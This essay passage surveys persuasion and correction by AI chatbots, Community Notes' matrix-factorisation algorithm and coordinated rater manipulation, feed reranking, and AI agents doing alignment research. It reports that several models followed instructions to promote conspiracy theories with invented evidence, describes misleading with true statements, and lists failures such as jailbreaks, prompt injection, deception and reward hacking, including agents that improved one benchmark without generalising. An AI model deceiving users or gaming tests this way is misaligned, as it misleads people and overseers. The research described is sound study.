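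It is encouraging that participants did not cling to false beliefs they had acquired ten minutes earlier. But the result is less informative about life outside the experiment, where nobody is likely to follow a misleading conversation with a warning and a point-by-point rebuttal. The correction also prevented the researchers from measuring how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The effects of the 2024 corrections persisted for two months, but there is no comparable figure for deception.

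### An instruction to use only accurate claims

The second experiment, with 814 people, used OpenAI's public version of GPT-4o. Its safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where researchers told it to, and raised belief by 11.9 points. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.9 points.

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers stopped allowing the same model to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It corrected beliefs about as well as before, reducing belief by 11.0 points, but when told to argue for a theory, it now raised belief by only 4.6 points. The share of false claims in those conversations fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent.

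There were two reasons for the drop. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations the model did not argue for the theory at all. It often began to set out the facts and ended up arguing the other way, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining 85.2 per cent, belief must have risen by nearly 8 points to produce the overall average:

(85.2% × 7.8) − (14.8% × 14.4) ≈ 4.5

If the model had always argued the side it was assigned, the accuracy rule would still have reduced its effect from 11.9 points to about 7.8. Weaker arguments account for roughly four points of the actual reduction, and switching sides accounts for about three.

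Because 7.8 points remain, honesty may not be enough. Most of the claims in favour of the theories were accurate even in the first two experiments. A model can mention a real government cover-up, leave out why it is irrelevant to the theory, and let the participant draw the conclusion. The researchers call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering", and a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will not detect it.

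Costello and colleagues did not register a separate plan for this experiment and describe its results as exploratory. But the effect was large, and in the fourth experiment they found something similar in a commercial model that had no such instruction.

### Four models with the same orders

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four models that were among the most capable at the time. The researchers left the developers' safeguards in place and again gave permission to invent evidence. These are the results when they told the models to argue for a theory:

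| Model | Average change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims among those supporting its side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite instructions to promote it, and people who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. Claude, Grok and Gemini followed their instructions. Claude and Grok changed people's beliefs slightly more when promoting a theory than when opposing it, while Gemini changed them more when opposing it.

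Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but three of the four had not. The table also shows no sign that lying makes a model more persuasive. Of the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but two much larger studies of political persuasion suggest the same.

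### More claims, fewer of them true

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 19 language models to try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument with information about the person added less than one point.

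The researchers then counted 466,769 checkable claims. Conversations with more of these claims were more persuasive, with each additional claim associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the share fell as the models became more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies.

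Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. In one method, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. The chatbot produced at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. Nothing in the training objective rewarded truth. With openly available models, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

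Falsehood itself doesn't appear to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims. This suggests that somebody correcting a false belief can insist on accuracy and lose little persuasiveness, as the third conspiracy experiment also found, but also that somebody spreading one has little reason to worry about accuracy.

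### Against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The same AI then coached the debaters, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

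The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote nearly 300 in under a second. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This result doesn't fit perfectly with the earlier one, since *Just the Facts* had found that halving the length of the replies didn't weaken corrections. One possible reason is that even the shortened corrections contained about 18 claims each, more than the slowed AI made.

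A listener can't look up 37 claims in 15 minutes, and people were very bad at noticing errors. Their sense that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

The AI also did better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate money. The fundraisers came from a British firm that had collected for Save the Children for years. People who talked to the AI gave the charity about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had an unrelated conversation. The fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence.

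### Whether the facts favour the corrector

Supporters of the neutrality thesis can cite most of this evidence. When allowed to lie, the same model moved people about equally far in either direction, and the people couldn't tell which direction was the honest one. The model's ability to produce plausible claims is useful to anyone, just as the ability to find software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders.

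The symmetry between correcting false beliefs and spreading them disappears when the chatbot has to tell the truth. Requiring accuracy barely weakens its ability to correct false beliefs, but reduces its ability to spread them by about three fifths. No comparable rule exists for software vulnerabilities, which are equally real for attackers and defenders. Facts therefore give correction an advantage, but only if someone makes the chatbot keep to them, which the listener can't do.

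The advantage is also limited to questions of fact. Nearly all the theories in the conspiracy experiments were false, so an honest survey of the evidence tended to refute them. Hackenburg and his colleagues mostly studied policies, such as those on taxation or immigration, where both sides can find accurate claims and the disagreement is partly about values. An accuracy rule would improve those conversations without favouring either side.

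Arguing against a conspiracy theory may have a second advantage over arguing for it, in its effect on what people are willing to say publicly. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would probably share a supporting post rose by less than nine points, which could have been chance. Gemini had no clear effect.

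People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately suspect, because passing on something false can embarrass them. If so, a false belief planted by a chatbot would spread less readily than a correction. But the posts were imaginary, and a campaign with its own automated accounts doesn't need its victims to post anything.

### Paid volunteers and everyone else

All these participants had agreed to take part and were paid, so the results may not apply to ordinary users, who can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this concern themselves in 2025, when they doubted that people would voluntarily keep up long, demanding political conversations outside a survey. Their 2026 paper adds that people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently.

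In the 2025 study, people had to stay for only two exchanges to be paid, but they averaged seven. When the researchers contacted participants again in 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, a little of the AI's effect remained, which is hard to explain if people had only been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, and some ask about politics without being paid.

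The follow-up also partly supports the objection. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The 2024 corrections seem to have lasted much better, although nobody has followed them for as long. Perhaps people remember a specific reason to doubt a specific claim for longer than a general case for a policy, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

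The harder problem for correction is getting people to start the conversation. Someone who is certain that the moon landings were faked has little reason to visit a chatbot built to change their mind. *Just the Facts* found no clear loss of effectiveness when participants knew what the AI was trying to do, but those participants had already agreed to talk to it. A propagandist can avoid this problem by hiding persuasion in a service people use for something else. The best chance for correction is probably also an ordinary assistant that answers accurately when a user mentions a conspiracy theory. The experiment in which the AI was told only to inform suggests that this could work without any attempt to persuade.

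### One instruction from the opposite use

The corrective chatbots kept the whole model, including its information and its ability to answer a particular person's reasons within seconds. The researchers had to rewrite only its instructions to change its purpose. Making it much less useful for deception required a further instruction to be accurate. GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can get a similar result without relying on whoever writes the instructions.

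People still could not check what the chatbot told them when it was used for a better purpose. A participant who gave up a false theory after hearing a dozen true claims had no more chance to verify them than one who adopted a theory after hearing a dozen false ones. Developers also keep their influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can affect the outcome of a public argument by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access.

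To make a corrective chatbot deceptive, someone only has to delete the accuracy rule and tell it to argue the other side, unless the developer has trained the model to resist. Such training protects only that developer's model. In the 2025 study, choosing the most persuasive reply made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Restoring people's beliefs is easier than controlling the technique, since one more conversation was enough to undo the deception, but somebody has to know that the person needs that conversation.

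## Recommendation algorithms used to find agreement

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter), puts corrections under misleading posts, where every reader can see them, whereas a corrective chatbot helps only the people who talk to it. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's work. X then decides which notes to publish using the kind of algorithm that online services use to guess what each customer will like. Those services mostly use it to give people more of what they already prefer, but X uses it to find notes that people with opposing preferences approve of.

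### Predicting what someone will like

A film service can record ratings in a table with a row for every customer and a column for every film. Most of the table is blank, because nobody has rated more than a few of the films. Matrix factorisation estimates the blanks ("matrix" is the mathematical word for such a table). It gives each customer and each film a number, called a factor, and multiplies the two to predict the customer's rating of the film. If violent films have positive factors and gentle ones have negative factors, a customer with a positive factor gets a higher predicted rating for a violent film than for a gentle one.

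Taste doesn't explain everything. Some films please nearly everybody, and some customers give high ratings to whatever they watch. The method therefore also gives each film and each customer an intercept, a number that it adds to every prediction involving them. The whole prediction is:

predicted rating = overall mean + user's intercept + item's intercept + (user's factor × item's factor)

Nobody specifies what the factors mean. The program starts with arbitrary numbers, compares its predictions with the ratings people have given, and gradually adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors.

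### Two ways to use the prediction

In Community Notes, raters take the place of customers and notes take the place of films. A rating is 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not. The factor usually ends up measuring political viewpoint, because that is what divides the raters most.

In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.2 and two raters both have intercepts of 0. Their factors are +0.9 and −0.9, so they usually disagree. Note A has an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of +0.8, so the first rater's predicted rating is 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 1.02.

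| | Note's intercept | Note's factor | Prediction for first rater | Prediction for second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.02 | −0.42 |
| Note B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

(The model doesn't keep its predictions between 0 and 1, so 1.02 just means that the first rater will almost certainly approve.)

A personal feed uses the whole prediction, so it would show note A to the first rater and note B to the second. Community Notes uses only the note's intercept, the approval left after the model accounts for shared viewpoint. It selects note B for everyone, including the first rater, who would have preferred A. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which takes its title from the programme's original name, describes this as a departure from the method's usual role in personalising content.

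The agreement rule also differs from a majority vote. If nine raters in ten share the first rater's views, the average prediction for note A is (0.9 × 1.02) − (0.1 × 0.42) ≈ 0.88, which is higher than note B's 0.70. A vote would select A because one side has more voters. The intercepts stay at 0.1 and 0.5, so the agreement rule still selects B.

### How the algorithm discounts one-sided approval

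The program also adds a penalty for every large number it uses, a standard precaution called regularisation. Without it, the program would read too much into accidents, since half the notes in the early data had four ratings or fewer. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues published, the program makes this total as small as it can:

squared errors + 0.15 × (squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (squared factors)

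The program therefore penalizes an intercept five times as heavily as a factor of the same size. Suppose ten left-wing raters approve a note and nobody on the right has rated it. A high intercept or a left-wing factor would explain those ratings, but the factor carries a smaller penalty, so the program treats the approval as mostly partisan. If right-wing raters then approve the note too, a factor can't explain both groups' approval, because changing it to raise the predicted rating for one group lowers it for the other. The program has to raise the intercept to fit both sets of ratings.

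Twitter published a note if its intercept was at least 0.40. It classed a note as unhelpful if the intercept was −0.08 or below, and notes in between needed more ratings. Twitter would therefore publish note B, while note A would need more ratings. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, made the rule strict because they thought publishing a poor note would do more damage than leaving out a good one.

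The program runs twice. After the first run, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66 per cent of the time, along with people who have written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half the raters. They keep out careless people, but they also reward raters for agreeing with everyone else.

In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be favourable, the reduction was 22 per cent. But Twitter had used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. In a new survey the following April, the reduction for matrix factorisation was 26 per cent.

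### Notes that arrive late or never

Twitter also hid notes from some users at random and compared their behaviour with that of users who could see them. People who saw a note were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the post above it.

Independent studies disagree about the total effect of notes. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one estimate that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61 per cent, and a later analysis by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. The most likely explanation is the timing of the notes. A study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), found that notes broadly reduce the spread of a post once they appear, but often appear after most of the spread has happened. For example, if 80 per cent of reposts come before the note,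 and the note halves the rest, the total falls by only 10 per cent.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) measured the delay for about 30,000 notes on health. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. But 87.9 per cent of notes never got a verdict and stayed in the "needs more ratings" category. Some of the delay comes from the agreement rule. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) points out that the algorithm has to wait for raters with different views, and that most of the post's spread may be over before enough of them arrive.

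*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes on all subjects from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed only 10 per cent of them, and 30 per cent of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so about 7 per cent of all the notes appeared and stayed up. The rule is strict partly to keep out bad or unnecessary notes, which many of the missing ones presumably were, but it also leaves out good ones.

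X can partly make up for a note's lateness because it knows who liked or reposted the post before the note appeared. It already notifies those people once a note has been up for 24 hours, and in July 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said it would also send them direct messages. These alerts may correct what people believe, but they can't undo the reposts.

### Raters who work together

The agreement rule makes it hard for one side to publish a note alone, but easier to block one. If right-wing raters organise to reject a note they would otherwise have accepted, its approval comes only from the left. The model then gives the note a larger factor and a smaller intercept, as it would for a partisan note.

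*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the Community Notes algorithm on more than fifteen thousand simulated datasets. Bad-faith raters could ruin the results when they made up as little as 5 to 20 per cent of all raters, depending on how polarised the others were. By working together, they could suppress chosen notes and leave most others unaffected, which would make the attack hard to notice. Real attackers would also have to get accounts accepted and behave well enough to pass the filters, so the real threshold may be higher.

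People have tried to manipulate note ratings. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy seeking methamphetamine, and a note correcting it earned "helpful" status within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, the note lost that status. Nobody can be sure that the subscribers caused this, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

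In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) attribute part of the problem to the model giving all raters equal influence once it has accounted for their ideology. They propose a revised model that should need fewer ratings and be harder to manipulate. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started with X's published algorithm for its own notes. It reports in its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) that it now calculates helpfulness and consensus separately before combining them.

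### Notes written by AI

X now lets people run AI programs that write notes, and human raters still decide which to publish. In a second arrangement, added in February 2026, X's own language model, Grok, drafts a note and contributors suggest improvements. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes both. In the experiments with corrective chatbots, by contrast, the model addressed the listener directly and nobody approved its arguments first.

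*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers helped increase the number of helpful notes that X displays by 86 per cent. Most of the AI writers' successful notes were on posts for which no human had proposed a note. Human writers still did well on fast-moving news and on subjects that need nuance.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a trial in which raters were somewhat less likely to publish an AI note than a human one. About 13 per cent of the AI's notes received a verdict of "helpful", compared with 18 per cent of human notes, but raters judged 1.1 per cent of the AI's notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1 per cent of human ones. The other 86 per cent of the AI's notes and 78 per cent of the human ones received no verdict. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, which submitted its notes later and so collected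 fewer ratings. The AI still had a higher success rate than about 85 per cent of human writers.

AI therefore helps much more with the shortage of notes than with the shortage of agreement. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a researcher who has studied election rumours for several cycles describes building a program to correct them. She found that accuracy and neutral wording did not guarantee that raters would publish a note. Software maintainers have a similar problem when AI reports flaws faster than volunteers can check them.

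### Changing the order of a feed

Community Notes don't change the rest of the feed. The feed algorithm that Twitter published predicted how likely a user was to react to each post in various ways, multiplied each prediction by a weight and added the results. Changing the weights changes the feed's purpose, and the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that platforms adjust them often. Outsiders can't set the weights, so researchers have used browser extensions to rearrange posts after the platform has chosen them.

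In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested reranking on 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising. The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers changed the feeds for the last seven.

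The extension moved polarising posts far down the feed for some participants, who afterwards felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group did. It added more polarising posts for others, who felt 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group. While reading, the first group also felt less anger and sadness and the second group felt more, but the researchers found no lasting change in emotion. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

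These changes are small, with wide margins of error, and a week is a short time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, following 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own side.

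The average change in hostility equals about two and a half years of the recent rise in American partisan hostility, but it is only 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. All five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, which makes the small average easier to believe, but only two had a clear effect by themselves. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added articles from credible news organisations.

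The ranking most similar to Community Notes, "Diverse Approval", replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. It had no clear effect on hostility. Selecting for agreement may therefore work better for a short factual note than for a whole feed, although a language model's predictions are also a poor substitute for real ratings from both sides.

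The experiments may have understated what a platform could achieve. They changed only what people saw in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones, and they couldn't change what anyone posted. If a platform rewarded constructive posts for all its users, politicians and journalists might write more of them. They might also learn to write posts that the classifier rates as constructive but that aren't.

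### Agreement is not truth

Agreement between groups is a stand-in for accuracy, much as clicks are for what people value, but two groups can agree on something false, or one can reject something true. Wojcik and colleagues conceded that nothing guarantees a minimum standard of accuracy in the notes, and that the algorithm might fail on the most divisive subjects and work well only on trivial ones.

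Recent evidence suggests that missing notes are the more common failure. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the American midterm elections. *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that only 13 had a note. One post without a note made the easily checked claim that New York and California had made it illegal to ask voters for identification. NewsGuard chose posts that matched its own list of false claims, so its figure doesn't describe X as a whole. The figure also doesn't show how often raters disagreed about a note and how often nobody wrote one.

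Defenders of the rule can reply that a correction must be convincing as well as true. Many Americans distrust professional fact-checkers, and *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* cites an experiment in which people of all political views trusted notes more than simple warnings that fact-checkers had disputed a post. The notes also give reasons and sources that readers can check. In Twitter's own surveys, the selected notes made people less likely to agree with misleading claims.

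This is a good defence of the notes that appear, but it doesn't address posts without one. It therefore supports adding Community Notes to professional fact-checking much more than replacing fact-checking with them. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, said notes were not an adequate replacement, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*.

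### Whether a platform would keep the new objective

Social media companies earn money by selling attention to advertisers. If a feed that reduces hostility also reduces the time people spend on it, a company has a reason to go back to the old ranking.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in the time people spent on X or in how often they liked and reposted posts. Stray and colleagues could detect smaller differences. On average, their rankings cut use of Facebook by 22 seconds a day and of Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased use of X by 19 seconds. They conclude that what is good for society doesn't always conflict with what is good for business, since X's existing feed evidently didn't maximize the time people spent there.

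The result for X refutes the claim that a less hostile feed must lose attention, but it is less reassuring about what companies will choose. Diverse Approval was the only ranking that reduced the time people spent on X. Across all five rankings, people also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mostly because of the added news and a ranking that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage did not clearly worsen people's experiences, so it looks like the best candidate for a company that wants a less hostile feed that still keeps people's attention.

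Community Notes has lasted since 2021, including through Musk's purchase of the company, perhaps because it interferes so little with the business. X can publish a note without changing the feed that brought the post to its readers. Making the whole feed favour agreement would require a much larger sacrifice, and the survival of Community Notes isn't evidence that X would make it.

### From the intercept back to the whole prediction

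Community Notes kept an ordinary recommender's equation, fitting method and need for many ratings. Twitter had to change the penalties so that the intercept would measure agreement across viewpoints, and use that one number for everybody. The feed experiments kept even more of the original system, because the platforms' own algorithms still chose most of the posts the researchers rearranged.

A film service can't judge a new film well until enough people have rated it. Community Notes inherited this weakness, which is more serious there because a correction, unlike a film, may be useless by tomorrow. Popularity also still matters, because contributors mostly annotate posts they come across while using X, so widely seen posts are more likely to get notes. The feed that determines which posts contributors see still has its old objective.

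X could turn the technique back to personalized recommendation with almost no work. The fitted model still contains a factor for every rater and every note, so X could use the whole prediction again to show raters the notes that suit their views, or look for the largest factors to find the most divisive notes. Piccardi's team showed how similar the two uses of a feed are by using the same scores to make some people warmer towards their opponents and others colder. X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, so outsiders could discover a change in how it selects notes, but they couldn't reverse it.

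## AI research agents used for safety research

X repurposed a recommendation algorithm mainly by changing the number used to choose what people saw. AI developers can redirect an automated researcher in much the same way, by changing the score it optimizes. Many developers hope to use such systems for alignment research, the study of how to make AI models behave as people intend. The same systems can also make the models more capable.

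### A loop that raises a score

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that let it search the web, write and run programs, and keep notes. It proposes a method, writes the code, runs an experiment, looks at the score and decides what to try next.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a team of agents that they built at Anthropic from Claude Opus 4.8. Four agents surveyed earlier research, then five others worked on the same problem in parallel. Each of the five read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. After another copy of Claude checked the code, the agent trained a small language model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results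 and code on a forum and continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

This loop works the same way whatever the score measures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists similar systems built to improve models or coding agents. One of them, Autoresearch, repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model to reduce its prediction errors. The same loop would be doing safety research if the score counted lies instead.

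### Safety work that finishes late

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and then criticises a plan for using AI agents in safety research. Agents start with practical tasks, such as running experiments and designing tests, under human direction. Researchers use this work to judge whether the next, more capable generation of agents is safe. That generation then helps to assess its successor, and people hand over more of the research each time. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the agents should be able to do the research the next one requires.

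The main objection is that the same agents also speed up the capabilities research that safety research has to keep pace with. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether automation will accelerate capabilities more than safety.

Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a new model and 12 months to work out how to make it safe, and starts both at the same time. Agents then double the speed of all the model-building work but only half of the safety work, because the other half depends on human judgement. Building the model now takes 6 months. The safety work takes 9, with 3 for the half that agents speed up and 6 for the rest, so it finishes three months after the model even though it is faster than before.

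This is a good reason not to assume that agents will solve the problem, but a poor reason not to use them for safety research. If the company in the example used agents only to build the model, its safety work would be six months late instead of three. How much the agents help depends on how much of the safety research they can do.

### Ten failures and how to score them

Chen and colleagues tested the agents on ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already had ways to measure:

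| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
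| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of the goal instead of the goal itself |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

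share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model behaved well in 60 per cent of cases and training raised this to 80 per cent, the method closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The program combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 33 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore had to improve results on every benchmark.

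A model can avoid harmful answers by becoming useless, so the program also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmark questions. Researchers then tested the methods on another benchmark that the agents had not been told about, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

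On the hidden benchmark, the leading method improved the model on all ten failures. The methods also reduced nearly all the failures in the simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, however, the results did not generalise, so a model can evidently learn to behave well on one test without behaving well elsewhere.

In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap, leaving most of the problem unsolved. The agents also tended to settle on approaches common in published research. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own better answers.

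### A contest with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks.

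The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

But Chen and colleagues say that the comparison between people and agents was not direct, mainly because the people had to submit their ideas without seeing how they scored. An agent whose first method failed could try another. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero, which is less surprising given that people could not revise ideas that failed.

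The agents also had more chances to get lucky. Their result was the best of roughly 150 methods, while people supplied only about four ideas for each failure. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by two points, the highest score would still be about five points above the average. The hidden benchmark and the simulated conversations suggest that the agents' success was more than luck, but the size of their lead over the human researchers is uncertain.

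Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new groups of agents a human idea to start from. These groups did no better than 30 that chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents could find a promising method without an expert's help. But people had still made the most important choices by deciding which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them.

A smaller experiment came closer to the plan of using one generation of models to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had been trying to raise this same audit score, so the result doesn't show that the two versions were almost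 equally safe in general.

### Research questions without a score

The same model did much worse when it had no score to raise. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the answers. The agents could not look up the results online, and the graders had spent months thinking about the questions.

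One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, most of the people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

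The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried to detect changes in the data, failed several times and concluded that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

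Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents responded by qualifying their claims instead of designing better experiments, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, attempted one of the questions with different software and made similar mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's lead researchers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. Still, the faults were serious enough that a more sympathetic reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

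These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. Both teams used Opus 4.8, but Chen's agents could tell within about an hour whether an idea had worked. The agents in the other study had to decide what would count as a good answer, and they failed at this.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's figures suggest that agents can be useful even though they can't yet do a whole research project well. In September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of AI's role in the company's research and development, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February,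 and did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks identified in its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI had done these tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Using Claude to judge Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness. Another is that the index measures who does the work, not how good or important it is, so an agent could lead a quarter of the tasks while people still chose nearly all the questions worth studying.

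METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

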